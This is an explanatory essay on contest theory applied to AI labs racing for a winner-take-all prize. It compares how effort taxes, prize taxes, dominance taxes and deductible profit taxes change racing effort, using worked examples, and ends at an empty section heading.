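# Taxing the Prize or Taxing the Effort in Winner-Take-All AI Races

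## What is a winner-take-all contest, and where would each tax enter it?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everyone bears the cost of effort but only some receive the prize. Lawsuits, lobbying and patent races are examples, and some economists also apply the term to companies trying to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A contest is winner-take-all when one competitor receives the whole prize. A government that wants such a competition to be slower or safer could tax either the effort or the prize. An effort tax falls on what labs spend on competing, whether or not they win. A tax on compute, the processing power that AI models need, is an effort tax on a single input. A prize tax falls on the gains from winning, and the government collects it after the race.

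*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, defines a contest by its contestants, the efforts they choose, the costs of those efforts, a prize, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. In an AI race, the contestants are labs. A lab's racing effort is whatever it spends to get ahead of rivals, and total racing effort is the sum over all labs. The prize is everything a lab gains by winning rather than losing, in money or otherwise. A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs. For example, a lab with a 40% chance at a prize worth 100 and costs of 25 has an expected payoff of 15 (own arithmetic).

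How much a lab should spend depends on how much its rivals spend, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the labs. If they all halved their spending, each might save money and keep the same chance of winning, but a lab that cut its spending alone would be less likely to win.

### How effort turns into winning

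In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If $x_i$ is the effort of lab $i$ and $p_i$ its chance of winning, then

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

The contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort earns a ticket. A lab with 60 of the 100 tickets will probably win, but the lab with the other 40 still has a 40% chance.

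An all-pay auction leaves no room for luck. The highest effort wins for certain and the losers still bear their costs:

$$p_i = 1 \text{ if } x_i \text{ is the highest effort, and } 0 \text{ if any rival's effort is higher}$$

Here 41 beats 40 just as surely as 60 does, and the extra 19 units buy nothing.

Amegashie (2012) describes these as the two most studied contests, and they turn out to be settings of one formula. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, writes it with an exponent $r$ on everyone's performance, which in the simple version is just effort:

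$$p_i = \frac{x_i^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r + \dots + x_n^r}$$

The exponent measures how decisive the contest is. At zero, effort has no effect on who wins. At one, the formula is the raffle, and as the exponent grows without limit it becomes the all-pay auction. The lab that spends 60 against a rival's 40 wins 55% of the time at an exponent of 0.5, 69% at 2, 88% at 5 and 98% at 10 (own arithmetic).

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries competing for superintelligence, uses a different formula for the same purpose. The front-runner's chance of winning depends on its lead divided by the level of technological uncertainty. When both countries hold back, a lead of one unit gives the front-runner a 98% chance if uncertainty is 0.25 and a 56% chance if it is 4 (own arithmetic). People who disagree about whether AI progress depends mostly on spending or on lucky discoveries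 can therefore use the same model with different values for uncertainty.

### How much of the prize the contest uses up

Rent dissipation is the share of the prize, which economists call the "rent", that contestants use up in competing for it. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, measure it as the total cost of competing divided by the prize's value in money. In the simplest Tullock contest, with $n$ identical labs that value every dollar equally, the share is $(n-1)/n$. Two labs use up half the prize, and ten use up nine tenths (own arithmetic).

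Labs spend more in an all-pay auction. A lab that spent a predictable amount would lose to a rival that spent slightly more, so labs have to vary their spending unpredictably, and only the average has a definite value. *Konrad (2007)* (2010), a set of online notes on a survey by the economist Kai Konrad, gives these averages for two contestants. When both put the same value on winning, each spends half of that value on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. When one lab values winning at 100 and the other at 60, the first spends 30 on average and the second spends 18 (own arithmetic). The lab that values winning less holds back, so the other can spend less too.

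Decisiveness also affects effort at the raffle end of the scale. In Corchón's solution for identical contestants, effort rises in proportion to the exponent up to an exponent of one. People likewise try less when luck plays a larger part in the experiments that Sheremeta reviews.

Real contests often look much cheaper than this. Lobbyists tend to spend little to influence decisions worth fortunes, a puzzle called the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues offer diminishing returns as an explanation: if the second billion matters less to the winner than the first, contestants will fight hard over small prizes and comparatively little over huge ones. If that is right, the amount a lab spends on an AI race is a poor guide to the size of the prize its owners have in mind.

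### Does AI development fit the description?

AI development partly fits the description of a winner-take-all contest, since a lab pays for chips, electricity and researchers before anyone knows whose model will come out on top, and the lab that comes second gets no refund. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the models of patent races that economists have developed since the 1970s. It separates the contest's effect on the pace of development from the effects of discounting, which makes an early payoff worth more than a late one, and of the hazard that one developer's speed imposes on everybody else.

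It is much harder to say whether the winner takes all. The case for an enormous prize rests mostly on what may happen at the end of the race. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, argue that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle any problem a person can, would hold a potentially world-dominating technology. They add that labour receives about two thirds of GDP in advanced economies, so a system that made labour far more productive would earn a great deal. Investors have acted on such hopes for a while. Naudé and Dimitri report that worldwide investment in AI start-ups rose from 1.74 billion US dollars in 2013 to 15.4 billion in 2017. AI developers now spend far more.

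Leads, however, have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped that index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. This count includes cases where a lab replaced its own leading model and kept first place, so labs have stayed ahead for longer than seven weeks at a time.

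First place also depends on who measures. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second, and Meta was the third-ranked lab. The order between countries has been steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

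It is tempting to conclude from all this that AI is not winner-take-all, but I don't think the numbers carry that far.

Frequent changes of lead are weak evidence about decisiveness, since two equal labs in an all-pay auction each win half the time. They are better evidence about the winner-loser gap, the difference between the payoffs of winning and losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the two separately. Uncertainty determines how reliably the front-runner wins, and a number between 0 and 1 determines how much worse off the loser is. If followers catch up within months, that number looks small. People who expect a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals and perhaps governments can no longer check the winner, will answer that a seven-month lead could be enough if it comes at the right moment. Past leads cannot settle this, because no lab has yet had such an advantage.

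### Where each tax enters a lab's payoff

Write $V$ for the prize. Without taxes a lab expects $p_iV - x_i$. An effort tax at rate $\tau$ raises the cost, while a prize tax at rate $t$ shrinks the prize:

$$\text{effort tax: } p_iV - (1+\tau)x_i \qquad\qquad \text{prize tax: } p_i(1-t)V - x_i$$

Suppose that the prize is 100, that losers earn nothing, and that a lab spends 20 whatever the tax. (A real lab would respond by spending less.) The outcomes are then as follows (own arithmetic):

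| | Lab wins | Lab loses | Winner-loser gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 80 | −20 | 100 |
| Effort tax of 50% | 70 | −30 | 100 |
| Prize tax of 10% | 70 | −20 | 90 |

Both taxes take 10 from a winner. The effort tax also takes 10 from a loser, so it doesn't change the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, while the prize tax narrows that gap because a loser doesn't pay it.

A government may want less racing effort or less recklessness, and these are separate goals. Recklessness means accepting a higher chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone to improve one's own odds of winning. A lab can do that without spending anything. For example, skipping a month of safety tests saves money, so an effort tax has no spending to tax, and it doesn't reduce the value of the better odds.

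An effort tax could even backfire if it covers safety work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets up a game in which two companies choose each round between a Safe move, which costs money and advances them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advances them one and a half steps and adds to their risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds the company that is ahead takes a prize of 100, unless a draw against its accumulated risk wipes out everything it earned. A tax on the cost of moving would make only the Safe move dearer. A tax on the prize would leave that cost alone and make the extra half step worth less. (The setback in this game hurts only the company that took the risk; a shared catastrophe is a different calculation.)

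Reducing racing effort is not obviously good either. Corchón observes that a planner would stop many fights over monopoly rights, since the fighting produces nothing of value, but might subsidise a research contest. Spending on AI presumably includes both kinds of effort.

### Naudé and Dimitri's race to AGI

Naudé and Dimitri's paper is an early attempt to get tax policy out of a contest model of AI. They start from a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cannot choose how capable they are, only how much safety to give up. Naudé and Dimitri let teams choose their investment instead. They call the result an all-pay contest because losers pay too, but the highest investment does not win for certain, so it is closer to a Tullock contest than to an all-pay auction. With two teams, team $i$ wins with probability

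$$p_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i + x_i + x_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the best chance its technology allows and $b_i$ stands for the difficulty of the research. It is possible that nobody succeeds.

The model makes the unusual assumption that each team maximises its chance of winning, provided that it expects at least to break even. A team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. This happens when the two teams' investments add up to $a_i/c_i - b_i$, where $c_i$ is the team's cost per unit and the prize is worth 1. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient invests that amount, and any other team stays out because it would make a loss. If both teams face a difficulty of 2 and a unit cost of 0.05, and their best chances are 40% and 30%, their coefficients are 6 and 4, so the stronger team invests 6 units and the weaker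 one nothing (own arithmetic).

Naudé and Dimitri infer that the number of serious competitors is unlikely to be very large, and they put it at about half a dozen. Strictly, the model predicts only one unless several teams tie. The quick turnover at the top of the capability rankings might mean that today's labs are close to a tie, or that their goal differs from the one the model assumes. If the stronger team in the example maximises profit instead, it invests only 1.5 units, the weaker team enters and invests 2.5, and total investment falls from 6 to 4 even though there are more competitors (own arithmetic).

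An intermediate prize, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, makes teams invest more because partial success now pays, so it works against the aim of cutting total racing effort. If it is worth half the main prize and the stronger team's best chance of winning it is 40%, that team's investment rises from 6 units to 10 (own arithmetic). Naudé and Dimitri nonetheless recommend that governments create such prizes by buying AI innovation. They argue that a higher bar keeps weaker teams out and that a public buyer can insist on safety constraints, but concede that the prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent.

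Under Naudé and Dimitri's tax, by contrast, the government announces in advance that it will tax the team that finds AGI, at a low rate if the system is friendly to human interests and at up to 100% if it is not. A tax rate of $t$ lowers the competition coefficient to $(1-t)a_i/c_i - b_i$. In the example, a rate of 25% cuts the stronger team's investment from 6 units to 4, and at 75% nobody enters (own arithmetic). Naudé and Dimitri compare a high enough rate to nationalising AGI and accept that taxing AGI would ultimately require international coordination.

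This is a prize tax, since only the winner pays and only after the race, but its rate depends on how safe the winning system is. That link to safety is the least developed part of the proposal. Teams in the model choose only how much to invest, so the mathematics shows that the tax reduces investment, but it is an assumption that the tax would also make the winner's system friendlier, because the model leaves that behaviour out. An effort tax would reduce investment too, by raising the unit cost $c_i$ in the same fraction. At a rate of one third, it would also bring the stronger team down from 6 units to 4 (own arithmetic).

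## Do the two taxes cut racing effort by the same amount?

The two taxes cut effort by the same amount in the simplest model of a race if the government sets matching rates, as in the example from Naudé and Dimitri's model. The result doesn't depend on their unusual assumption about what teams want, since it also holds for labs that maximise profit, whether the contest works like a raffle or the biggest spender always wins. The taxes differ in how much money they raise and how much profit they leave to the labs, so a government could still have reasons to prefer one.

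### How much labs spend without a tax

Consider $n$ identical labs in a Tullock contest for a fixed prize $V$, and write $X$ for total racing effort. Lab $i$ chooses its effort $x_i$ to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

$$\frac{x_i}{X}V - x_i$$

One more unit of effort costs the lab 1 and improves its chance of winning by $(X-x_i)/X^2$. (In a raffle, another ticket helps less if you already hold most of them.) The lab keeps spending until the improvement is worth exactly what it costs:

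$$\frac{X-x_i}{X^2}V = 1$$

Every lab faces the same condition, so they all choose the same effort, $X/n$. Putting that into the condition gives

$$X = \frac{n-1}{n}V$$

With three labs and a prize of 900, total effort is 600. Each lab spends 200, wins a third of the time and has an expected profit of 100. If the others stayed at 200, a lab that spent 100 would expect a profit of 80, and one that spent 300 would expect 86 (own arithmetic).

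Corchón proves that a contest of this kind has no other equilibrium. If there were several, a tax might move the labs from one to another, and a formula for only one of them might not predict the tax's effect. In Corchón's more general version, each unit of effort costs $c$, and total effort is $(n-1)/n$ times $V/c$. Total effort depends on the prize and the cost only through their ratio, so doubling the cost of effort has the same effect as halving the prize.

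### Why matching rates have the same effect

There are two ways to write a lab's expected payoff under an effort tax at rate $\tau$:

$$p_iV - (1+\tau)x_i = (1+\tau)\left[\,p_i\,\frac{V}{1+\tau} - x_i\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the payoff of an untaxed lab that competes for a prize of $V/(1+\tau)$. Multiplying all of a lab's possible payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which of them is the largest, just as counting in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which investment is best. So a lab that pays the effort tax chooses the same effort as an untaxed lab with the smaller prize. A lab that faces a prize tax at rate $t$ competes for $(1-t)V$. Both taxes therefore lead to the same effort when

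$$1-t = \frac{1}{1+\tau}$$

An effort tax of 25% cuts racing effort by the same amount as a prize tax of 20%. Likewise, an effort tax of 100% matches a prize tax of 50%, and 900% matches 90% (own arithmetic). The matching effort tax always has the higher rate, and it can rise without limit. A prize tax stops at 100%, where nobody would race for money.

This argument never uses the Tullock formula. The chance of winning, $p_i$, can depend on everyone's effort in any way, so the proof also covers all-pay auctions and contests between unequal labs. It even covers labs that can escape their debts through bankruptcy. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2013), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, discuss a contest between entrepreneurs who borrow money for research and go bankrupt if they lose. Because bankruptcy limits their losses, two such labs would together spend 600 on a prize of 900, compared with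 450 if they had to repay. A 100% effort tax and a 50% prize tax would each reduce the 600 to 300, as long as bankruptcy cancels a lab's effort tax along with its other debts (own arithmetic).

The proof does need the following assumptions:

- The effort tax covers everything labs spend on getting ahead. If it covers chips but not researchers, labs can hire more researchers.
- The prize tax covers the whole prize, including anything other than money, and the winner actually pays it.
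- Labs cannot deduct their research costs from the gains on which they pay the prize tax.
- Racing doesn't bring closer a catastrophe that would hurt the labs themselves. Neither tax changes the size of that loss, so it would not shrink along with the prize.
- Labs are risk-neutral, which means that they care about their average payoff and not about how widely it varies.
- The same labs compete with and without the tax, and all of them face the same rate.

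### The effort tax costs the labs nothing

In the example with three labs and a prize of 900, a 100% effort tax and a 50% prize tax both turn the contest into one for 450. Total effort halves, but the money ends up in different places (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Effort tax of 100% | Prize tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total racing effort | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 300 | 450 |
| Expected profit of each lab | 100 | 100 | 50 |

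In every column, effort, revenue and the profits of the three labs add up to 900.

The labs lose nothing under the effort tax. Each lab used to spend 200 on the race, and now spends 100 on the race and 100 on the tax. Since its rivals do the same, it still wins a third of the time. The government collects money that the labs would otherwise have used up trying to outspend each other. This only works if every lab pays, because a lab that paid the tax alone would fall behind. *Taxation of Rent-Seeking Activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1997), which studied taxes on spending and on realised profits in both Tullock contests and all-pay auctions, also found conditions under which a tax does not reduce firms' profits.

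At matching rates, the prize tax raises $tV$ and the effort tax raises $t$ times what labs would have spent without any tax. In a Tullock contest, the effort tax therefore raises half as much as the prize tax with two labs, two thirds as much with three, and nine tenths as much with ten (own arithmetic). The extra revenue from the prize tax comes out of the labs' profits, so labs would probably prefer the effort tax and finance ministries the prize tax, even though both slow the race equally.

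If labs disliked risk, the two taxes would no longer cut effort equally, because the effort tax leaves more at stake. In the example, winning rather than losing is worth 900 under the effort tax and 450 under the prize tax. Suppose each lab would accept a certain 352 in place of a 50% chance of 900, and is equally cautious however rich it is. Untaxed effort is then 493. The effort tax still halves it, to 247, but the prize tax only lowers it to 275, because a smaller prize also makes racing less of a gamble (own arithmetic). Risk aversion can also make the outcome harder to predict. *Risk Aversion in Symmetric and Asymmetric Contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) gives an example in which identical risk-averse contestants have one equilibrium where they all spend the same and others where they don't.

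Diminishing returns, which Dickson and colleagues use to explain cheap lobbying, make a bigger difference because they apply to the prize but not to the cost of effort. If a prize's value to a lab grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money is worth twice as much, a 50% prize tax reduces effort by only 29%. The government would need a 75% prize tax to match a 100% effort tax (own arithmetic). A lab whose owners are already very rich might well behave this way.

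Chowdhury and Sheremeta warn that such equivalences could fail outside the model. In laboratory contests, people make mistakes and enjoy winning for its own sake, and most are risk-averse.

### When the biggest spender always wins

The taxes are just as interchangeable in an all-pay auction. In the earlier example, one lab values winning at 100 and the other at 60. The weaker lab will never spend more than 60, so the stronger lab could win for certain by spending slightly more than that, for a net gain of about 40.

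In equilibrium, every amount the stronger lab might spend must earn it the same expected profit of 40, or it would stop choosing the less profitable amounts. Spending almost nothing earns 40 only if the lab wins 40% of the time, so the rival must spend nothing 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the rival picks an amount between 0 and 60, with each amount equally likely. The stronger lab always picks its amount this way, which leaves the rival with an expected profit of zero whatever it spends up to 60.

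Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, give a formula for total expected effort in such a contest, where $v_1$ is the higher value and $v_2$ the lower:

$$\frac{v_2(v_1+v_2)}{2v_1}$$

Without a tax, the two labs together spend 48 on average. A 100% effort tax and a 50% prize tax each cut this to 24, because either one affects effort as if the prize's value to the labs had fallen from 100 and 60 to 50 and 30. The weaker lab wins 30% of the time in all three cases. The effort tax raises 24 in revenue on average and leaves the stronger lab's expected profit at 40, while the prize tax raises 44 and cuts that profit to 20 (own arithmetic).

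A raffle between the same labs would use up less, 37.5 before the tax and 18.75 after it (own arithmetic). The tax halves the amount used up in both contests, but which contest uses up more depends on how unequal the labs are. Mealem and Nitzan report that the raffle uses up more than the all-pay auction when the stronger contestant values winning more than about 2.4 times as much as the weaker one, because a very weak contestant makes little effort in an auction it can win only by outspending its rival.

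If the labs are identical, the two taxes also raise the same revenue on average. Without a tax, two labs that both value winning at 100 spend 100 between them on average, which leaves them no profit. Under the 100% effort tax, they spend 50 on racing and 50 on tax. Under the 50% prize tax, they spend 50 on racing and the winner pays 50 in tax (own arithmetic). Both taxes therefore collect only money that the labs would otherwise have spent on racing. The only remaining difference is that the prize tax raises exactly 50, while revenue from the effort tax varies with the labs' spending.

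The equal split of revenue disappears again when labs don't know how much their rivals value winning. Sela and Minchuk (2021), in *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information*, find that an effort tax still leaves contestants' profits unchanged. Their prize tax is a fixed sum instead of a percentage, so a contestant who values winning at less than that sum stays out.

In one of Sela and Minchuk's examples, two contestants each value winning at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and a prize tax of 0.5 maximises the sum of effort and revenue. Total effort falls from 0.333 to 0.042, and the tax raises 0.375. An effort tax would need a rate of 700% to reduce effort as much, and would raise 0.292 (own arithmetic). Sela and Minchuk conclude that, when costs are linear, the prize tax is better for an organiser who wants both effort and revenue.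 For a government that wants less racing, the advantage of the prize tax would be that it raises more money for the same cut in effort.

Taxing labs at different rates can eliminate the benefit. Mealem and Nitzan study organisers who tax one contestant's prize and use the money to top up another's. In the example with values of 100 and 60, suppose the government takes 20 from the stronger lab if it wins and gives 20 to the weaker lab if that one wins. Both labs now value winning at 80, so the contest is even and total effort rises from 48 to 80. On average, the tax covers the subsidy (own arithmetic). A government that tried to slow the race by taxing only the market leader, and spent the money on helping its challenger catch up, could therefore speed it up.

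All of this is based on a small literature. Minchuk and Sela (2024) write in *Carrots and sticks* that economists have done little research on taxing contests, and that most of it assumes contestants know how much their rivals value winning.

### Effort depends on the winner-loser gap

The examples so far give losers nothing, but a lab that comes second will usually still have customers. If the winner earns $W$ and each loser earns $L$, a lab's expected payoff is

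$$p_iW + (1-p_i)L - x_i = L + p_i(W-L) - x_i$$

The lab receives at least $L$ whatever happens, so only the gap between the winning and losing prizes, $W-L$, affects how hard it races. In a Tullock contest between $n$ identical labs, total effort is $(n-1)/n$ times this gap. This matches Chowdhury and Sheremeta's formula for two contestants, in which each contestant's effort is a quarter of the gap.

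A flat profit tax takes the same percentage from the winner and the losers. A dominance tax falls only on what the winner earns above what a loser earns. Suppose that there are three labs, that the winner earns 1,200 and that each loser earns 300. The results are as follows, with earnings counted before labs pay for their effort and any tax on it (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Flat profit tax of 50% | Dominance tax of 50% | Effort tax of 100% |
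|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's earnings | 1,200 | 600 | 750 | 1,200 |
| Each loser's earnings | 300 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Winner-loser gap | 900 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total racing effort | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 900 | 450 | 300 |
| Expected profit of each lab | 400 | 200 | 350 | 400 |

The flat profit tax and the dominance tax reduce effort equally because both halve the gap between what a lab earns by winning and by losing. The flat tax raises twice as much revenue because it also takes 150 from every lab. Each lab pays that 150 whether or not it wins, so the charge doesn't affect how hard it tries to win.

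A tax on everything the winner earns, with losers exempt, would cut effort more than either tax. At 50%, it would reduce the gap to 300 and total effort to 200. Paying each loser 450 would also narrow the gap and reduce effort to 300, as the two taxes do, but it would cost the government 900 instead of raising money (own arithmetic).

Chowdhury and Sheremeta generalize from cases like these. Different contests can produce the same effort but leave contestants with very different payoffs, so the designer can decide how to divide the money separately from how hard people compete. If a government only wants less racing, its choice between a flat profit tax and a dominance tax depends on revenue, fairness and practicality.

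The flat tax is easier to run because the government only needs to know each lab's profits. A dominance tax also requires an estimate of what the winner would have earned by losing, and the winner would have reason to argue for a high estimate because that lowers its tax. If the government estimates 600 when the true figure is 300, a 50% dominance tax takes 300 from the winner instead of 450, and total effort falls only to 400 (own arithmetic).

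### How much racing is too much?

A government can use matching rates to get the same reduction in effort from either tax, but matching the rates doesn't determine how large that reduction should be. If the prize were fixed and effort only determined who received it, the ideal amount of racing would be close to zero. But AI research also creates something of value, and the prize may well be larger when labs put more effort into the research.

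Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, studies this case. The prize is $R(X)$, which rises with total effort, but by less and less. Effort is at its efficient level when one more unit of it adds exactly one unit to the prize. Chung proves that contestants in the simplest Tullock contest always go beyond that level, however many of them there are. The reason becomes clear from a lab's payoff in a different form:

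$$\frac{x_i}{X}R(X) - x_i = \frac{x_i}{X}\left[R(X) - X\right]$$

Each lab receives a share of the net gain in brackets. The net gain is largest at the efficient level of effort, so a lab that makes slightly more effort hardly changes the net gain but increases its own share. Every lab therefore wants to exceed the efficient level.

Chung's worked example uses a prize that grows with the square root of total effort. If $R = A\sqrt{X}$, then

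$$X_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{A^2}{4} \qquad\qquad X_{\text{untaxed}} = A^2\left(\frac{2n-1}{2n}\right)^2$$

Three labs spend about 2.8 times the efficient amount. If $A$ is 60, they spend 2,500 to create a prize of 3,000, for a net gain of 500. If they spent 900, they would create a prize of 1,800, for a net gain of 900 (own arithmetic).

A prize tax at rate $t$ replaces $A$ with $(1-t)A$ in the labs' calculations. With three labs, effort falls to the efficient level when $(1-t)\times\tfrac{5}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives a prize tax of 40%. An effort tax would have to be 67% to have the same effect. With two labs the rates are 33% and 50%, and as the number of labs grows they approach 50% and 100% (own arithmetic).

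Both taxes reduce effort more here than in a race for a fixed prize. The 40% prize tax reduces it by 64%, because less effort means a smaller prize, which makes effort less worthwhile. The effort tax also lowers the labs' profit, which it does not do when the prize is fixed. Their combined profit falls from 500 to 300 under the effort tax and to 180 under the prize tax, although the net gain to labs and government together rises by 400 (own arithmetic).

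Now suppose that each unit of effort also does 0.5 units of harm to people outside the labs. One more unit of effort is then worthwhile only if it adds at least 1.5 to the prize, so the efficient level drops from 900 to 400. Reaching that level takes a prize tax of 60% or an effort tax of 150%. Adding 50 percentage points for the harm to the earlier effort tax of 67% would not be enough, because at 117% the labs would still put in 533 units of effort. When total effort is lower, each unit takes more of the prize away from rivals, so the incentive to put in too much effort is stronger at 400 than at 900. Correcting that incentive at 400 takes an effort tax of 100%, and the harm adds the other 50 points (own arithmetic).

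Chung's result holds only if effort affects the outcome strongly enough. The general model raises effort to an exponent, as in the formula that connects the raffle to the all-pay auction. Below a certain exponent, which is 0.5 in the square-root example, labs spend too little because the outcome depends mostly on luck and they share the benefits of their work with their rivals. With an exponent of 0.25, three labs would spend only 44% of the efficient amount (own arithmetic). A tax would then worsen the shortfall, and the government should subsidise research instead.

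A more important objection for AI is that Chung's model treats the winner's prize as all that society gains from the research. As Chung notes, an innovator usually cannot capture the full value of an innovation, and this discourages investment. Suppose that the rest of society gains as much from AI research as the winner does. The efficient level in the example is then 3,600, so the 2,500 that three untaxed labs spend is too little. If each unit of effort also does 0.2 units of harm to outsiders, the efficient level falls to 2,500, and with more harm than that the labs spend too much (own arithmetic). People who agree about how labs compete can therefore disagree about whether to tax or subsidise them, depending on how they weigh what the public gains from AI against the harm that racing might do.

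### When racing and useful work share a budget

These corrective rates also assume that the government can tax racing separately from other work. In practice, a lab might train a model partly to serve paying customers and partly to stay ahead of a rival, and nobody could tell how much of the spending went to each purpose. Rothschild and Scheuer (2015), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, analyse a similar problem. People in their model divide their time between productive work and rent-seeking, which benefits the person doing it partly or wholly at the expense of others. The government sees only each person's total income.

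An obvious solution would be to scale down the ideal tax. If rent-seeking accounts for a tenth of all income, and the right tax on rent-seeking alone would be 100%, then the tax on all income should be 10%. Rothschild and Scheuer show that this is usually wrong, because a tax also changes how people divide their time. When everyone works less there is less rent-seeking, and when there is less rent-seeking, those who still do it have less competition and earn more from it. Some people then move out of productive work. For a population of identical people, the best tax rate on all income is

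$$\frac{sT}{1+(1-s)\sigma\Delta}$$

Here $s$ is the share of income that comes from rent-seeking, $T$ is the ideal tax on rent-seeking alone, and $\sigma$ measures how readily people switch between rent-seeking and productive work. $\Delta$ measures how much more rent-seeking hurts other rent-seekers than productive workers. If people compete for a fixed sum and switch fairly readily ($\Delta$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1), the best rate in the example is about 5% instead of 10%.

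The correction can be far larger. In another of their examples, half of all income comes from rent-seeking that pays twice as much as it is worth to society. The obvious tax rate would be 25%, but if people always move to whichever activity pays more, the best rate is close to zero, because discouraging one person from rent-seeking makes room for someone else. If rent-seeking mostly harms productive workers, $\Delta$ is negative and the best rate is higher than the obvious one.

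Rothschild and Scheuer model income taxes on individuals, so none of these percentages applies directly to AI labs. The mechanism could still matter for an effort tax on a lab's entire budget. If racing mainly hurts other racers, such a tax would reduce competition in the race, and labs might respond by moving researchers into it from useful products. The best rate would then be lower than the rate calculated for pure racing. If racing mainly hurts everyone else, for instance by raising the price of chips that hospitals and universities also need, the best rate would be higher.

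A dominance tax would be narrower because it spares the ordinary profits that a losing lab also earns. That is an advantage to the extent that the winner's extra profits come from arriving first, but the tax also discourages useful work if those profits come from building something better. Rothschild and Scheuer recommend caution even to a government that knows exactly how much total harm rent-seeking does, because the right tax also depends on who bears that harm.

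## What happens when research costs can be deducted from taxable profit?

A tax on profit does not slow the race if every lab can deduct the full cost of racing and the government gives the losers tax refunds for their losses. The prize tax matched the effort tax in the earlier examples because the winner paid tax on the gross prize, without deducting what it had spent to win. Ordinary company taxes allow that deduction, so how much they slow a race depends on which labs can use it, and when.

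### A full deduction cancels the tax

Take the three labs that compete for a prize of 900 and spend 200 each. Under a 50% profit tax with full deductions, the winner pays tax on 700. Each loser has made a loss of 200, and the government pays it 100. A lab's expected payoff is

$$p_i(1-t)(V-x_i) - (1-p_i)(1-t)x_i = (1-t)(p_iV - x_i)$$

The tax halves both what a lab can gain from another unit of effort and what that unit costs, so the lab's best choice stays the same and total effort stays at 600.

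The labs don't benefit from the deductions, since each has an expected profit of 50 with or without them. A 50% tax on the gross prize raises 450 and cuts total effort to 300, while the profit tax raises 150 and leaves effort at 600. The deductions therefore cost the government 300, all of which the labs spend competing with each other (own arithmetic).

Losers don't need refunds if they have other profits to deduct their research costs from. In the earlier example where the winner earns 1,200 and each loser earns 300, a loser that spends 200 still has a taxable profit of 100, so it can use its whole deduction. A flat 50% profit tax in that example halves racing effort if costs aren't deductible, but has no effect on effort if they are (own arithmetic). An ordinary profit tax would therefore do little to slow a race between companies that expect to stay profitable whoever wins.

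An effort tax reduces effort even if labs can deduct it. With a profit tax $t$ and an effort tax $\tau$, a lab's expected payoff is $(1-t)[p_iV-(1+\tau)x_i]$, and a 100% effort tax still halves effort.

### Brown's cash-flow tax

Economists have known a version of this result since 1948, when E. Cary Brown showed that a tax on a company's cash flow leaves its investment decisions unchanged. Under such a tax, the company deducts the whole cost of an investment immediately and receives a refund if its deductions exceed its income. The government in effect pays a share of the costs and takes the same share of the proceeds. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 110. With a 50% tax, the company gets 50 back at the start and keeps 55 at the end, so it earns 10% on the 50 it put in itself, just as it would earn 10% without the tax.

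Racing effort is also an investment, though its return depends on what rivals do. When research costs are deductible, the tax changes neither a firm's incentives nor its rivals', so the equilibrium stays the same.

Brown's result requires that companies get the full value of their losses and that the tax rate stay constant, according to the review in *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited* (Boadway, Sato and Tremblay, 2016). Instead of getting an immediate refund, a company can carry a loss forward and deduct it from later profits, as long as the loss grows with interest and the company is certain to use it eventually. At 5% interest, a loss of 100 grows to 116 in three years. Deducting that from profits taxed at 50% saves 58, which is worth 50 today (own arithmetic).

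Boadway and colleagues cite Norway's taxes on offshore petroleum as an example of full relief for losses. Such relief is less common in proposals for taxing companies in general. They note that well-known British and American plans for cash-flow taxes did not include refunds for companies that close down with unused losses. Under those plans, a lab that spent everything on the race, lost and closed down would get no refund.

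The condition that the tax rate stay constant also matters, because a race may last for years. Suppose labs deduct their costs at a rate of 21% while they race, and expect the government to tax the gross prize at 50% afterwards. Each unit of effort then costs a lab 0.79 and each unit of the prize is worth 0.5, so total effort in the example falls from 600 to 380 (own arithmetic). A special tax on the winner could therefore slow the race without changing existing deductions, but only if labs expected it while still deciding how much to spend.

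A refund might even speed up a race between labs that are short of cash. Boadway and colleagues model entrepreneurs with limited money of their own, who borrow from banks that have to pay to check whether a borrower is really bankrupt. If the banks can deduct this expense, a cash-flow tax with full relief for losses increases investment. The simple contest model leaves this out because it assumes that every lab can afford whatever effort it finds worthwhile. (Relief for losses also affects how attractive risky projects are, which is a separate matter from how much labs spend in total.)

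### When only the winner can deduct

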